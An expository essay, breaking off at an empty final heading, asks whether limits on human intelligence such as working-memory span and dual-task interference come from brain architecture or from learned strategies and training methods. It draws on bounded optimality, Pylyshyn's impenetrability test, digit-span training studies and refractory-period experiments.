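# Whether the limits of human intelligence come from the brain or from the methods that produce intelligence

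## What the question asks and how it can be tested

People can keep only a few items in mind while they think, do only one demanding thing at a time, reason slowly, and need years to master a field. Psychologists have measured these limits of human intelligence, but where they come from is an open question. The brain may impose them through its size, its wiring and the speed of its cells. Or the brain may be capable of more, and the limits may come from the methods that turn it into a capable mind: evolution, learning, teaching and culture. The answer bears on how much better education could get and how far machines with different hardware and training might go beyond people.

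Someone who tries to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head might fail because the mental store that holds the intermediate results is too small. That would be a limit of *fixed architecture*, the structure and capacities of a mind that experience does not change over the period considered. Or the store might be large enough, but the person learned a clumsy way of multiplying. The fault would then lie with the *strategy*, a learned procedure that a mind runs on its fixed architecture. It would also lie with the *production method*, the process that made this mind what it is, because better teaching or better learning would have supplied a better strategy.

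The same person would predict fair coin tosses correctly only about half the time, as would any other mind, whatever its size or schooling, because the information needed to predict them is not available. This is a *problem limit*, which can also arise when the information is complete but the computation is too long for any machine.

### What "architecture" and "algorithm" mean

Both words have one meaning in cognitive science and another in machine learning, and the two literatures are easy to misread side by side.

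Cognitive scientists took the term "architecture" from computing, where it means the hardware structure that makes a machine programmable. The same computer can keep inventories, play games or edit manuscripts, depending on the program in its memory. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, define the architecture of the mind as the fixed system of mechanisms that underlies and produces cognitive behaviour. They argue that if this architecture did its job perfectly, one could predict what a person does from their goals, knowledge and task alone. In practice, the architecture also affects behaviour, as seen in the speed of thought, memory errors and slips of the tongue.

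Architecture in this sense is different from tissue or circuitry. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1998) illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. If the calculator prints faintly, the reason is physical. If it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although it adds both equally fast, the reason is the procedure it follows. If the last digit of an answer is off by one, the reason may be the size of the registers that hold its numbers. Register size is part of the architecture, and two calculators made of quite different parts can share it.

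In cognitive science, an "algorithm" is the procedure that the mind runs. The vision scientist David Marr separated the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical material that carries out the steps (the implementation level). Newell, Pylyshyn and the psychologist John Anderson developed parallel schemes for cognitive architectures, which Varma (2014) describes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*. Cooper and Peebles (2015) give the algorithmic level a privileged role, partly because it is hard to infer what a part of the brain does from its activity.

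In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the design of a neural network, including how many layers it has and what connects to what. "Algorithm" often means the learning rule, such as gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) step by step to reduce its errors. The trained weights encode the procedure that the network then follows, which nobody writes by hand. Cognitive scientists call this kind of procedure the algorithm, so their term corresponds to a network's trained weights, while the machine-learning term corresponds to the brain's learning rule. From here on, a machine's fixed architecture means its hardware and network design. The production method includes the learning rule, the data and the training objective. A strategy is a procedure that a mind has learned.

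Evolution sits awkwardly in this scheme. It built the brain, so over a million years the brain's structure is a product of method, while over one lifetime it is fixed architecture. That is why the definition of fixed architecture mentions a period. Machine learning has a close analogue in metalearning, or learning to learn, which Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares with evolution. An inner loop trains a network on a task, and an outer loop adjusts the starting point so that the inner loop gets further on little data. In one popular version the starting weights are $\theta$, and a single training step on task $t$ gives

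$$\phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the error on that task and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The outer loop looks for the $\theta$ that makes the errors after this step, summed over all the tasks, as small as possible. What it hands over is an *inductive bias*, which is everything other than the data that shapes what a learner concludes. On this comparison an infant is an inner loop with a very good $\theta$.

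A person cannot replace the brain's learning rule with another. Researchers can vary the rule in a neural network while keeping the structure fixed, but in people they can vary only teaching, practice and strategy. Human experiments therefore test only a small part of what "method" covers.

### The best program for a given machine

To tell how much of a shortfall in intelligence comes from the brain and how much from the method, we need a standard for the best that a given machine can do. Russell and Subramanian (1995) supplied one for artificial agents in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* because they were dissatisfied with the existing standards. One of these, perfect rationality, requires an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived. No agent can do this outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation, and computation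 takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet this standard and still take $10^{50}$ times too long to choose its move.

Their own standard applies to programs, not to single actions. An agent consists of an architecture $M$ and a program $l$. The architecture is a fixed interpreter that runs the program one time step after another, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run. Write $V(l, M, E)$ for the average utility that the program earns when $M$ runs it in the environments $E$. An agent has the property of *bounded optimality* if its program is

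$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

that is, the best program that this machine can run in these environments. The perfectly rational agent, by contrast, follows $f_{\text{opt}}$, the best of all conceivable mappings from perceptions to actions, whether or not any machine could compute it in time. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. The program that searches every line of play to the end does pick the best move, and it loses on time. Yet eight megabytes are about 67 million bits, so the memory can hold some $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. A tiny fraction of these play legal chess, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions.

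Adding and subtracting the score of $l_{\text{opt}}$ splits the gap between an ideal agent and an actual one:

$$V(f_{\text{opt}}, E) - V(l, M, E) = \big[V(f_{\text{opt}}, E) - V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, E)\big] + \big[V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, E) - V(l, M, E)\big]$$

The first bracket is the shortfall that remains even with the best program this machine could run, and it is the architecture's share. The second bracket is the gap between that program and the one the machine actually runs. This is the method's share, because the method produced the program that is running. Neither bracket can be negative.

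Russell and Subramanian describe a toy agent with three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and yields an expected reward of 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. A deadline falls at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent collects the reward of the best procedure it has finished by then. If it runs only the 2-second procedure, it finishes in time in 80% of cases and earns 0.16 on average. The best program runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, and earns 0.25. An ideal agent that needed no time to compute would earn 0.7, assuming that the slowest procedure finds the best action there is. The agent that runs only the 2-second procedure therefore falls 0.54 short of the ideal, with 0.45 of the gap due to the architecture and 0.09 due to the method.

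Problem limits affect this formula in two ways. Missing information lowers the ideal agent's score, because the ideal agent has only the same perceptions to go on. For example, the best possible predictor of coin tosses is right half the time. The length of a computation does not affect the ideal agent's score, so a problem too long for any machine inflates the first bracket and looks like a defect of the machine at hand. Separating the problem's limits from the machine's requires comparing the machine with the most powerful one anyone could build, and attributing to the architecture only what switching to that machine would gain.

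Russell and Subramanian also treat the learning algorithm as external to the agent, and they list agents that learn for themselves as an open question. A person's program changes every day, but the formula still applies if $l$ stands for what the person can do at a given moment, after a given course of training.

### Why the evidence is asymmetric

Nobody knows $l_{\text{opt}}$ for chess on an eight-megabyte computer, and nobody is close to knowing it for the brain. The two brackets therefore cannot be measured directly, and experiments can only bound them.

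Suppose a new way of training raises people's score on some task from 30 to 50 without changing the fixed architecture of their brains. Then the best program for those brains scores at least 50, so at least 20 points of the original shortfall came from the method. A single success is enough to prove this, without any theory of the brain. If ten ways of training all leave the score at 30, the best program might score 30, or it might score 90 and be one that nobody has tried. The failures are evidence that the brain is the limit, and stronger evidence if the attempts were serious and unlike one another, but no number of them would prove it.

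The toy agent shows what proving an architectural limit would require. For a deadline at a known time, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is the best single procedure that fits into the time. With six seconds, the ceiling is 0.5, however the procedures are arranged. But the proof holds only for the three procedures on the list. Adding one that earns 0.7 in four seconds would raise the ceiling on the same machine. No one has such a list for humans, so stronger evidence for a brain limit must come from elsewhere. One source is comparisons that vary the architecture while the method stays roughly constant, between species or between networks of different sizes. The other is arguments that apply to any learner or any program on the machine, such as a bound on how much it can store or how little data it can learn from.

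Practice physically changes the brain, which makes training studies harder to interpret. People who train for months to recall strings of digits improve a great deal, but this proves that their method had limited them only if the training did not change their memory capacity. A test therefore has to distinguish a change in strategy from a change in capacity.

### Pylyshyn's test for fixed architecture

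Pylyshyn's original criterion, given in *Computation and cognition* (1980), was that a function belongs to the fixed architecture only if purely cognitive factors such as goals, beliefs and tacit knowledge cannot influence it. He called such functions cognitively impenetrable. An influence counts against a function only if the behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given the content of the belief. Alcohol slows people's reactions, but not by giving them information, so the slowing is not evidence that knowledge influences those reactions.

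His clearest illustration is a box that sends English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. An observer who doesn't know this records the pulses for a long time and notices that a double pulse regularly precedes a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. A computer model could easily reproduce this regularity but would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. A single pulse is the letter e, a double pulse is i, and the longer pattern is c, so the observer has found the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the same box sends German or French, the regularity disappears even though the wiring is unchanged, which shows that it came from what the pulses represented.

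Pylyshyn applies the same reasoning to people. When someone looks at a mixture of yellow and red light, it looks orange, whatever they believe. When they only imagine a yellow filter sliding over a red one, they can give the overlap any colour they like, and if they "see" orange it is because they remember how colours mix. A well-known experiment by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn is harder to judge. His subjects memorised a map, focused on one place in their mental image of it, and pressed a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the second place was further away, and most researchers concluded that mental images have something like spatial extent. Pylyshyn suggests asking people to imagine instead that a light goes out at the beach and another comes on at the lighthouse. People don't seem to need to travel across the image to see the second light, which led him to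 suspect that the scanning times reflect what people know about moving across real distances.

The test is as one-sided as the evidence from training. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, grants that it can show that a function is not basic but cannot show that the analysis has gone far enough. Finding still smaller steps is, in his words, "largely a matter of being clever". An experimenter also observes only the whole person, so a change in behaviour may come from a component other than the one under study. A penetrable function can also look impenetrable when people fail to draw conclusions that their beliefs support, because they forget or do not bother.

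Pylyshyn allows the architecture to change through maturation, illness and perhaps long repetitive practice, but not in the way that behaviour changes when people find something out. His test therefore separates knowledge from capacity, but a capacity that grows with practice would pass it even though it is not fixed in the sense that matters for human limits. The boundary between knowledge and capacity is also disputed. Pylyshyn held that perception as a whole depends on belief but contains a component that belief cannot penetrate. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, argue that there are genuine cases in which thought penetrates perception, and that these count against any strongly sealed-off module.

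### When the shares depend on the order

Even with every score in hand, "how much is due to the brain?" may have no single answer. Suppose a small machine and a large one, each with a poor production method and a good one, reach these invented scores:

| | Poor method | Good method |
|---|---|---|
| Small machine | 10 | 20 |
| Large machine | 12 | 60 |

The larger machine adds 2 points with the poor method and 40 with the good one. The good method adds 10 points on the small machine and 48 on the large one. The total gain, from 10 to 60, is 50 points in either order, but someone who enlarges the machine first will credit the machine with 4% of it, and someone who improves the method first will credit the machine with 80%. The 38-point difference between the machine's two contributions appears only when the larger machine and the good method are combined, so it belongs to neither alone. Averaging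 over the two orders gives 21 points to the machine and 29 to the method, which hides this joint effect. The order would not matter if the larger machine added the same amount under both methods.

Bounded optimality divides the shortfall from ideal performance in a fixed order. It keeps the machine fixed, improves the program as far as possible, and attributes the remaining gap to the architecture. If the small machine can score at most 20 and the ideal is 60, the architecture accounts for 40 points. An engineer who kept the poor method and bought the large machine might gain only 2 points. Both figures can be correct, because the first is measured with the best program and the second with the poor method.

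This effect is not limited to invented numbers. If the toy agent's machine becomes four times faster, an agent that runs only the 2-second procedure barely improves, from 0.16 to 0.19, while one that runs only the 7-second procedure improves from 0.21 to 0.58. The slower procedure finds better actions, and the extra speed lets it finish. On the original machine, the choice between the two procedures would have seemed to matter little.

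*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compares better hardware with better methods on real computers, using programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. One team consisted of solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a 2019 computer with a 2.6-gigahertz processor. The other consisted of solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer, a 467-megahertz Pentium III. Each run was limited to 900 seconds. In the table above, this design compares the 12 (old method, large machine) with the 20 (new method, small machine). It shows which single upgrade helps more but omits the cell with both upgrades. The choice of formulas also matters. The experimenters wanted formulas that were hard enough to be interesting but not entirely out of reach for old solvers or old hardware, and a harder set could have favoured the other team.

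### Griffiths's three constraints

Thomas Griffiths, who works in psychology and computer science at Princeton, tries to explain why human thinking has the form it has, which measuring a gap does not do. He takes as given that people have limited time, limited computation and limited communication between brains, and asks what a good solution under these constraints would look like. In the terms above, he holds $M$ fixed and derives features of $l_{\text{opt}}$.

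Griffiths argues that people have to learn fast because their time is limited. People who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived among tigers, and even a lifetime offers less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens of text (words or pieces of words). Griffiths estimates that a person would need more than 5,000 years of continuous speech to say that much. Engineers can often get more data for a system that learns too little, but the amount available to a person is more or less fixed, so a good inductive bias has to make up the difference. The length of life also affects how long people should explore. Information is more valuable when there are more chances left to use it, so Griffiths expects people to explore when young and exploit what they know later.

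Limited computation leads to subgoals. From any position of a Rubik's cube, 20 moves or fewer suffice, but the shortest solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through stages such as completing one side, and the whole method fits into a booklet. Griffiths describes this kind of choice with *rational metareasoning*, in which an agent chooses the computation $c$ that maximises

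$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x|a)}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the utility of an outcome $x$, and $p_c(x|a)$ is how likely that outcome seems, after the computation, if one takes action $a$. Once the effort of thinking is included, 50 moves from a booklet can be better than 20 moves from a table too large for anyone to memorize.

Limited communication leads to culture, because people cannot copy what they have learned directly into one another, as machines can, and have to use language, teaching and writing. Griffiths likens the growth of knowledge over generations to a particle filter, an algorithm that approximates probabilistic inference with a population of guesses. Each person holds one hypothesis, and members of the next generation choose whom to learn from, favouring those whose hypotheses explained the evidence well. The group can then approximate an inference that no member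 had the data to make. In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) give a related account in which scarce time and computing power push the brain towards learning from one or two examples and breaking hard problems into simpler ones.

The account is persuasive about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size. It works only to the extent that people are near the best program for their brains, which is the point in dispute. A person could learn far more slowly than their brain permits and still need much less data than GPT-3. The three constraints also don't divide neatly between architecture and method. A brain's processing power and the lack of any channel for copying one brain into another are both architecture, but the lack of a channel also affects the method because it slows down teaching. The claim that subgoals are unnecessary given enough computation holds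 for the cube, which computers have solved. For many larger problems, no machine has enough computation, so machines may also need to work in stages.

Griffiths points out that all vertebrates share these limitations. A gazelle has little time to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity and no way of copying its experience into another gazelle, yet it has neither language nor schools. Something besides these three constraints must explain why humans have both. The explanation could lie in the brain, in the method, or in an interaction between the two.

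## Memory span before and after practice

Griffiths takes limited computation as given, and one of the tightest limits on it is the size of *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep active while thinking. Psychologists often measure it by digit span, the number of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them read out at one per second. Most adults manage about seven. The number varies so little between people and between kinds of material that psychologists long treated it as a basic property of human memory. Between 1978 and 1980, a student at Carnegie Mellon University raised his digit span to about 80 by practising.

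### How one student learned to recall 79 digits

K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported the experiment in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). Faloon was the student, whom Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not all practice makes perfect* as thoroughly typical. More than 230 hours of practice took his span from 7 digits to 79. Chase and Ericsson describe the procedure in more detail in *Skilled Memory* (1980), where they call him S.F. He practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. When he repeated a list correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and when he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. After each list he described what had gone through his mind.

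For the first four days S.F., like nearly everyone, repeated the digits to himself and learned to set aside one or two groups of three digits while he rehearsed the rest. This got him to eight or nine digits, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. The next day his span jumped by four standard deviations. S.F., a serious long-distance runner, had started to treat the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages and dates for groups that could not be times, so that 896 was a very old man of 89.6 years and 1943 was near the end of the Second World War. After a hundred sessions he could code 95% of the digits he heard.

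To test whether his span depended on the codes, Chase and Ericsson gave him lists without running times, at a stage when he had no other codes. His average span fell from about 16 digits to under 13. It would probably have fallen further if he had not found workarounds, such as converting the impossible time 5:64 into 6:04 and remembering that he had converted it. Lists of only running times raised his span from about 15 to 19.5.

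S.F. needed more than codes to reach 79 digits. Someone who can keep four groups of four digits in order can recall 16, and S.F. did get stuck at about 18, which he recalled as three running times and six digits that he was still repeating to himself. He then began to combine his groups into larger groups, and later arranged these in clusters. At 80 digits, he had 22 small groups in a tree, and he avoided putting more than four on one branch. When the experimenters asked him to name the group before or after a given one, he took 4.4 seconds if both were on the same branch and 10.1 seconds if they were not, as expected if he was searching a tree. Chase and Ericsson call this arrangement a *retrieval structure*, a fixed set of places in long-term memory where he could store his codes and find them again.

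Another participant did without one. She invented codes based on dates and times of day that were as good as S.F.'s, and she kept pace with him up to about 18 digits, or four coded groups. She stayed at that level for several weeks and gave up after about 100 hours. The experimenters taught S.F.'s system to a second runner, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions (Chase and Ericsson, 1982, *Skill and Working Memory*). *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more young adults with average spans who learned to recall 80 to 90 digits, although the experimenters chose one person's digits to suit that person's knowledge of history. An unusual gift therefore probably doesn't explain S.F.'s success.

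### A bound on the brain's share

Imagine a list of 100 random digits, read at one per second, and count a person's span as their score on it. An ideal agent would score 100, because it has heard every digit. S.F. began with a score of 7, a shortfall of 93. After practice he scored 79, so the best program for his brain scores at least 79, and the shortfall splits as follows:

$$93 = \underbrace{\big[100 - V(l_{\text{opt}})\big]}_{\text{architecture: at most } 21} + \underbrace{\big[V(l_{\text{opt}}) - 7\big]}_{\text{method: at least } 72}$$

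Practice recovered 72 digits, and the brain can account for no more than the remaining 21.

The brain may account for far less. S.F. was still improving when the experiment ended, and his best span of 82 digits already lowers the figure to 18 out of 100. The Association for Psychological Science's *Extreme Memory* describes a demonstration in which the memory competitor Nelson Dellis recalled 98 of 100 digits. That would lower the figure to 2 if one could assume the same brain and the same pace of presentation.

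The bound also depends on the length and pace of the list. On a list of 1,000 digits, the brain's limits could account for up to 921 digits that S.F. missed after the same practice, although S.F. himself would be no different. When Chase and Ericsson presented three digits per second, he could not form his codes in time and fell back to eight or nine digits. It was more than a year and a half before he could code at such speeds at all, and even then he managed only about 11 digits at five per second. The experiment therefore proves much less about the method's share for fast lists.

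The figure of 72 depends on the assumption that practice did not change S.F.'s fixed architecture, and the evidence for this is unusually good. After three months of practice with digits, his span for consonants was still an ordinary six or so, whereas a larger short-term store would have held more letters too. He never made a single code out of more than five digits. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds between hearing a list and recalling it, he lost little except the last group, because the others were already in long-term memory. By the end he could recall over 90% of all the digits he had heard in an hour's session, while a beginner remembers almost none. Chase and Ericsson conclude that his short-term store held three or four units throughout. He had learned to pass digits through it into long-term memory, which is much larger.

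S.F.'s late gains are harder to classify. His codes and retrieval structure were essentially complete after 100 hours of practice, yet his span kept growing for another 150 hours. His pauses between groups shrank to less than a second, and Chase and Ericsson attribute the late gains to faster storage and retrieval. Pylyshyn's test can't settle whether such a speed-up is a learned skill or a change in capacity, but S.F.'s consonant span was ordinary, which suggests that the speed-up was limited to the digit codes.

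### Seven items or four chunks

The number seven comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. He counted in *chunks*, groups of items that a person remembers as one unit because they already know the group. The string "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters, but an American reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember. *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, which uses this example, proposes that people keep only the four labels active and retrieve the letters from long-term memory when they need them. If so, people should take longer to name a particular letter from this string than from a random string.

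Nelson Cowan argues in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. Cowan suggests that people can exceed this limit because, although attention can hold only so many chunks, other stores keep more items for a limited time without attention.

*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises experiments by Chen and Cowan in which participants recalled lists of single words or of word pairs they had learned beforehand. When participants had to keep speaking during the task, which stopped them from silently rehearsing, they recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was one word or a pair, so the pairs doubled the number of words recalled. When they could rehearse and had to recall the list in exact order, they did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs, which suggests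 a limit on words rather than chunks. The number of chunks recalled therefore looks constant only when rehearsal does not obscure it.

Expertise also appears not to change the number of chunks a person can hold in short-term memory. Chase and Ericsson (1982) review studies in which chess masters saw a position for a few seconds and reproduced it almost perfectly, while novices placed three or four pieces. When the pieces were scattered randomly, the masters did as badly as everyone else. They had learned to see familiar patterns, each of which takes up one chunk. However, the masters often recalled more than seven patterns, and later work found that most of these were not in short-term memory. Like S.F., the masters had apparently learned to store them elsewhere. *Developmental Abilities to Form Chunks in Immediate Memory* concludes that the number of chunks does not change with practice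 or expertise in adults, but does grow during childhood. Pylyshyn would expect this of fixed architecture, since he allows it to mature.

The size of a chunk is also limited. Two students trained by Martin and Fernberger (1929) raised their digit spans by grouping digits in fives, but failed when they tried groups of six. S.F.'s codes also stayed at three or four digits, and his later progress came from nesting them. How much fits in a chunk seems to depend on what the person already knows, and few people know a six-digit number as well as they know "FBI".

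A chunk may not take up less room in memory than its parts. People might store every word separately, lose some of the detail, and use their knowledge of the familiar phrase to fill it in. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) reports six experiments that compared this explanation with compression, in which the chunk does take up less room. The results suggested that people reconstruct two-word chunks and compress three-word chunks. If people do reconstruct the smaller chunks, Chen and Cowan's three chunks do not correspond to three slots in memory.

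The count also varies with the material. People can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes, according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*. A fixed capacity in bits fits these numbers badly, because eight random digits carry about 27 bits, while six words drawn from a list of 1,000 carry about 60. A fixed number of chunks fits the digits and words better, but doesn't by itself explain why people recall so few cubes.

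### Trying to enlarge the store

S.F. worked around his small memory store, but researchers have also tried to enlarge the store itself, hoping that people would then do better on tasks they had not practised, an effect called *transfer*. One common exercise is the n-back task, in which a person watches a stream of letters or positions and reports whether each one matches the one *n* steps earlier. Interest surged in 2008, when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a demanding version raised scores on reasoning tests. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled the studies that followed and found no convincing gain in reasoning compared with control groups that had done some other activity.

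A more recent analysis, *Can we enhance working memory?*, combined 33 comparisons covering 2,729 participants and estimated the effect of training on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, at 0.007 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.105 to 0.118). Studies with larger gains in working memory did not show larger gains in intelligence, which fits poorly with the idea that a larger working memory makes people reason better.

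*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of exercise that many earlier analyses had pooled. Span training asks people to hold items and repeat them, as S.F. did. Updating training, such as n-back, also makes them keep replacing the items. Across 55 studies with 3,492 participants, training on one kind improved performance on the other by 0.146 standard deviations. Span training had no measurable effect on abilities outside working memory (0.008), while updating training improved them by 0.120 standard deviations, which would be just under two points on a scale like IQ, where the standard deviation is 15.

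Fu and colleagues interpret the contrast as evidence that more demanding training transfers better, but the difference between the two kinds of training missed the usual threshold for significance both within working memory (p = 0.073) and outside it (p = 0.076). Their criteria also required a control group but not one with an equally engaging task, so participants' expectations could explain part of a small gain. Both analyses are compatible with a true effect on other abilities of around 0.1 or less.

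These failures are evidence of a brain limit, but most of the attempts were modest. Half the effect sizes or studies that Fu and colleagues grouped by dose came from seven hours of training or less. S.F. trained many times longer, and his consonant span still did not grow. Dresler and colleagues directly compared learning a mnemonic technique with practising n-back. According to Scientific American's *Don't Forget*, the mnemonic group improved markedly on memory tests and the n-back group did not. Brain scans of the mnemonic group showed no structural change, but their patterns of activity across regions came to resemble those of memory champions.

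### A chimpanzee and untrained students

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults. The study tested three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring. Numerals appeared scattered across a touch screen, and white squares then covered them. The animal had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. In the hardest version, the numerals were visible for 210 milliseconds, and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was more accurate than every human who tried it.

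Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the humans had not practised. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two university students adequate practice, and both substantially outperformed him. In an earlier test, two other practised people had already matched his accuracy. The apparent difference between brains disappeared once the humans had practised. As in the contest between old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one, both the machine and the method had differed in the original comparison.

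Discover reported that Ayumu's mother, Ai, the first chimpanzee to learn Arabic numerals, did worse than both her son and the students. Species alone therefore could not explain the scores, which was a reason for caution from the start. The later experiments show that the best program for a human brain does at least as well as Ayumu did. But nobody knows Ayumu's best possible score, and two students are a small sample, so the experiments do not show that chimpanzees have a smaller memory store than people.

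### Why the store is so small

Many theorists explain the limit as a fixed number of slots. If there are $K$ slots and $N$ items, the chance that a randomly tested item is in the store is $K/N$ whenever $N$ is larger than $K$. With four slots and eight items, a person remembers half the items and has to guess the rest. On a rival view, the store is a single resource that people divide among all the items. If the total is $J$, each item gets a precision of $J/N$, so people remember each item less precisely as more are added. A span of four is then the point at which imprecision causes too many errors for the test being used. This would explain the shaded cubes, which a person may have to store in more detail than a patch of colour. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that theorists increasingly agree that attention sets the limit, but not on how to define or measure the resource.

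Some of the disagreement may be about what the store holds. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember word lists of varying length and tested them on one word at a time. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely a word from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of which went where, an error that neural networks trained on pictures and text also make. Oberauer analysed the responses with one model that assumes all-or-nothing memories and another that assumes graded ones, and concluded from both that longer lists impair the links between items and their places but leave memory for the items themselves intact.

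A limit can also follow from the way a brain codes information, even if no mechanism fixes the number of items at four. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, represent each item as a long string of ones and zeros and form a chunk by averaging the strings. If the average keeps the most common value at each position, the average of three random items matches each of them at 75% of positions. The match falls to 69% with five items and 66% with seven, where 50% is chance, so each item becomes harder to recover as more are added. The model shows that such a limit is possible, but not that the brain works this way.

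All these accounts treat the limit as something the brain cannot exceed. In 2018 Ronald van den Berg and Wei Ji Ma proposed instead that the brain could store more but saves the cost of doing so, because precise neural signals are expensive. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that a test covers one of $N$ items at random, that an item stored with precision $J$ produces an error of $1/J$, and that each unit of precision costs $\lambda$. The best policy minimises the expected error plus the cost of storing all the items:

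$$\frac{1}{J} + \lambda N J \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad J^{*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N}}$$

When the number of items rises from one to four, the precision of each halves, whereas a fixed resource would cut it to a quarter. The total resource used, $NJ^{*}$, doubles, so it is not fixed. Each item is stored less precisely because it is less likely to matter.

On this account, the best program for a brain that takes many resources to run can include a small memory store. The brain's architecture sets the penalty $\lambda$, but either evolution or the individual may have set the balance between that penalty and accuracy. If evolution fixed the balance, a few weeks of n-back training should not change it, which fits the weak results of such training. If people adjust it from task to task, they should remember more when more is at stake. In the simplified version, giving errors four times the weight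 would double the precision of every item.

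## Doing two tasks at once

People can keep only a few chunks in mind, and they also have trouble choosing two actions at once. Few people notice this in daily life, when they talk while driving or read on an exercise bicycle. But *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews laboratory studies in which two easy tasks interfere drastically with each other, even though one needs the hand and the other the voice. Psychologists disagree about whether the brain forces people to handle the tasks one at a time or people choose to.

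### The delay in milliseconds

In the standard experiment, a person responds to two signals in quick succession. They might hear a tone and say whether it is high or low, then see a letter and press one of two keys. The experimenter varies the interval between the signals. The first response usually takes about the same time whatever the interval, but the second takes longer as the interval shrinks, typically by several hundred milliseconds according to Maquestiaux, Bertsch and Hartley (2015). Psychologists call this slowing the *psychological refractory period* effect, by loose analogy with the pause after a neuron fires.

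The delay also appears when people respond with a hand and a foot, or with a foot and the voice, so the muscles are not the cause. Surprise is not the main cause either, because the delay persists when the interval is the same on every trial and nearly disappears when people can ignore the first signal.

Suppose each task consists of recognising the signal, choosing the response and making the movement. For the tone these stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds, and for the letter 100, 150 and 100. Done alone, the tasks take 400 and 350 milliseconds. Suppose also that a person can make only one choice at a time. The choice about the tone ends 300 milliseconds after the tone sounds. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has recognised it by 150 and must wait another 150 to start choosing a key. The key press comes 500 milliseconds after the letter instead of 350.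 For an interval of $s$ milliseconds, the second response takes

$$RT_2(s) = 350 + \max(0,\; 200 - s)$$

Below 200 milliseconds, every millisecond taken off the interval adds one to the second response. Experiments often come close to this one-for-one exchange.

### One teller in the bank

Pashler compares the choice stage to a bank with a single teller. If a customer dawdles at the counter, the next customer waits that much longer. If the first customer dawdles afterwards, while counting the money, nobody else is delayed. The next customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly without losing time, as long as the teller is still busy. Lengthening each stage of a task separately should therefore reveal which one is the bottleneck.

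Pashler and Christian had people answer the first signal with three key presses instead of one. This took about 489 milliseconds longer in one experiment but delayed the spoken response to the second signal by only 64 milliseconds, so the second task does not have to wait for most of the movement. When experimenters dimmed the second signal, which makes it slower to recognise, this delayed the second response less when the two signals were closer together. In the example above, an extra 50 milliseconds spent recognising the letter would not delay the response, because they would fall within the 150-millisecond wait.

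McCann and Johnston made the second task's choice harder by shuffling which key went with which shape. The second response slowed by about 60 milliseconds at every interval between the tasks, as expected if people cannot start choosing the second response until they have chosen the first. Retrieving a memorised word also has to wait, but recognising familiar things does not. People searched a display for a green T almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone as they did when the two tasks were well separated in time.

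These experiments show where the queue occurs, but not why. Pashler distinguishes a structural bottleneck, which people cannot change, from a strategic one, which they adopt by choice. For example, people might do two tasks in turn because doing them together would cause errors. Both kinds of bottleneck would produce the same response times. Most of his evidence also comes from people with only modest practice.

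### Queueing by choice

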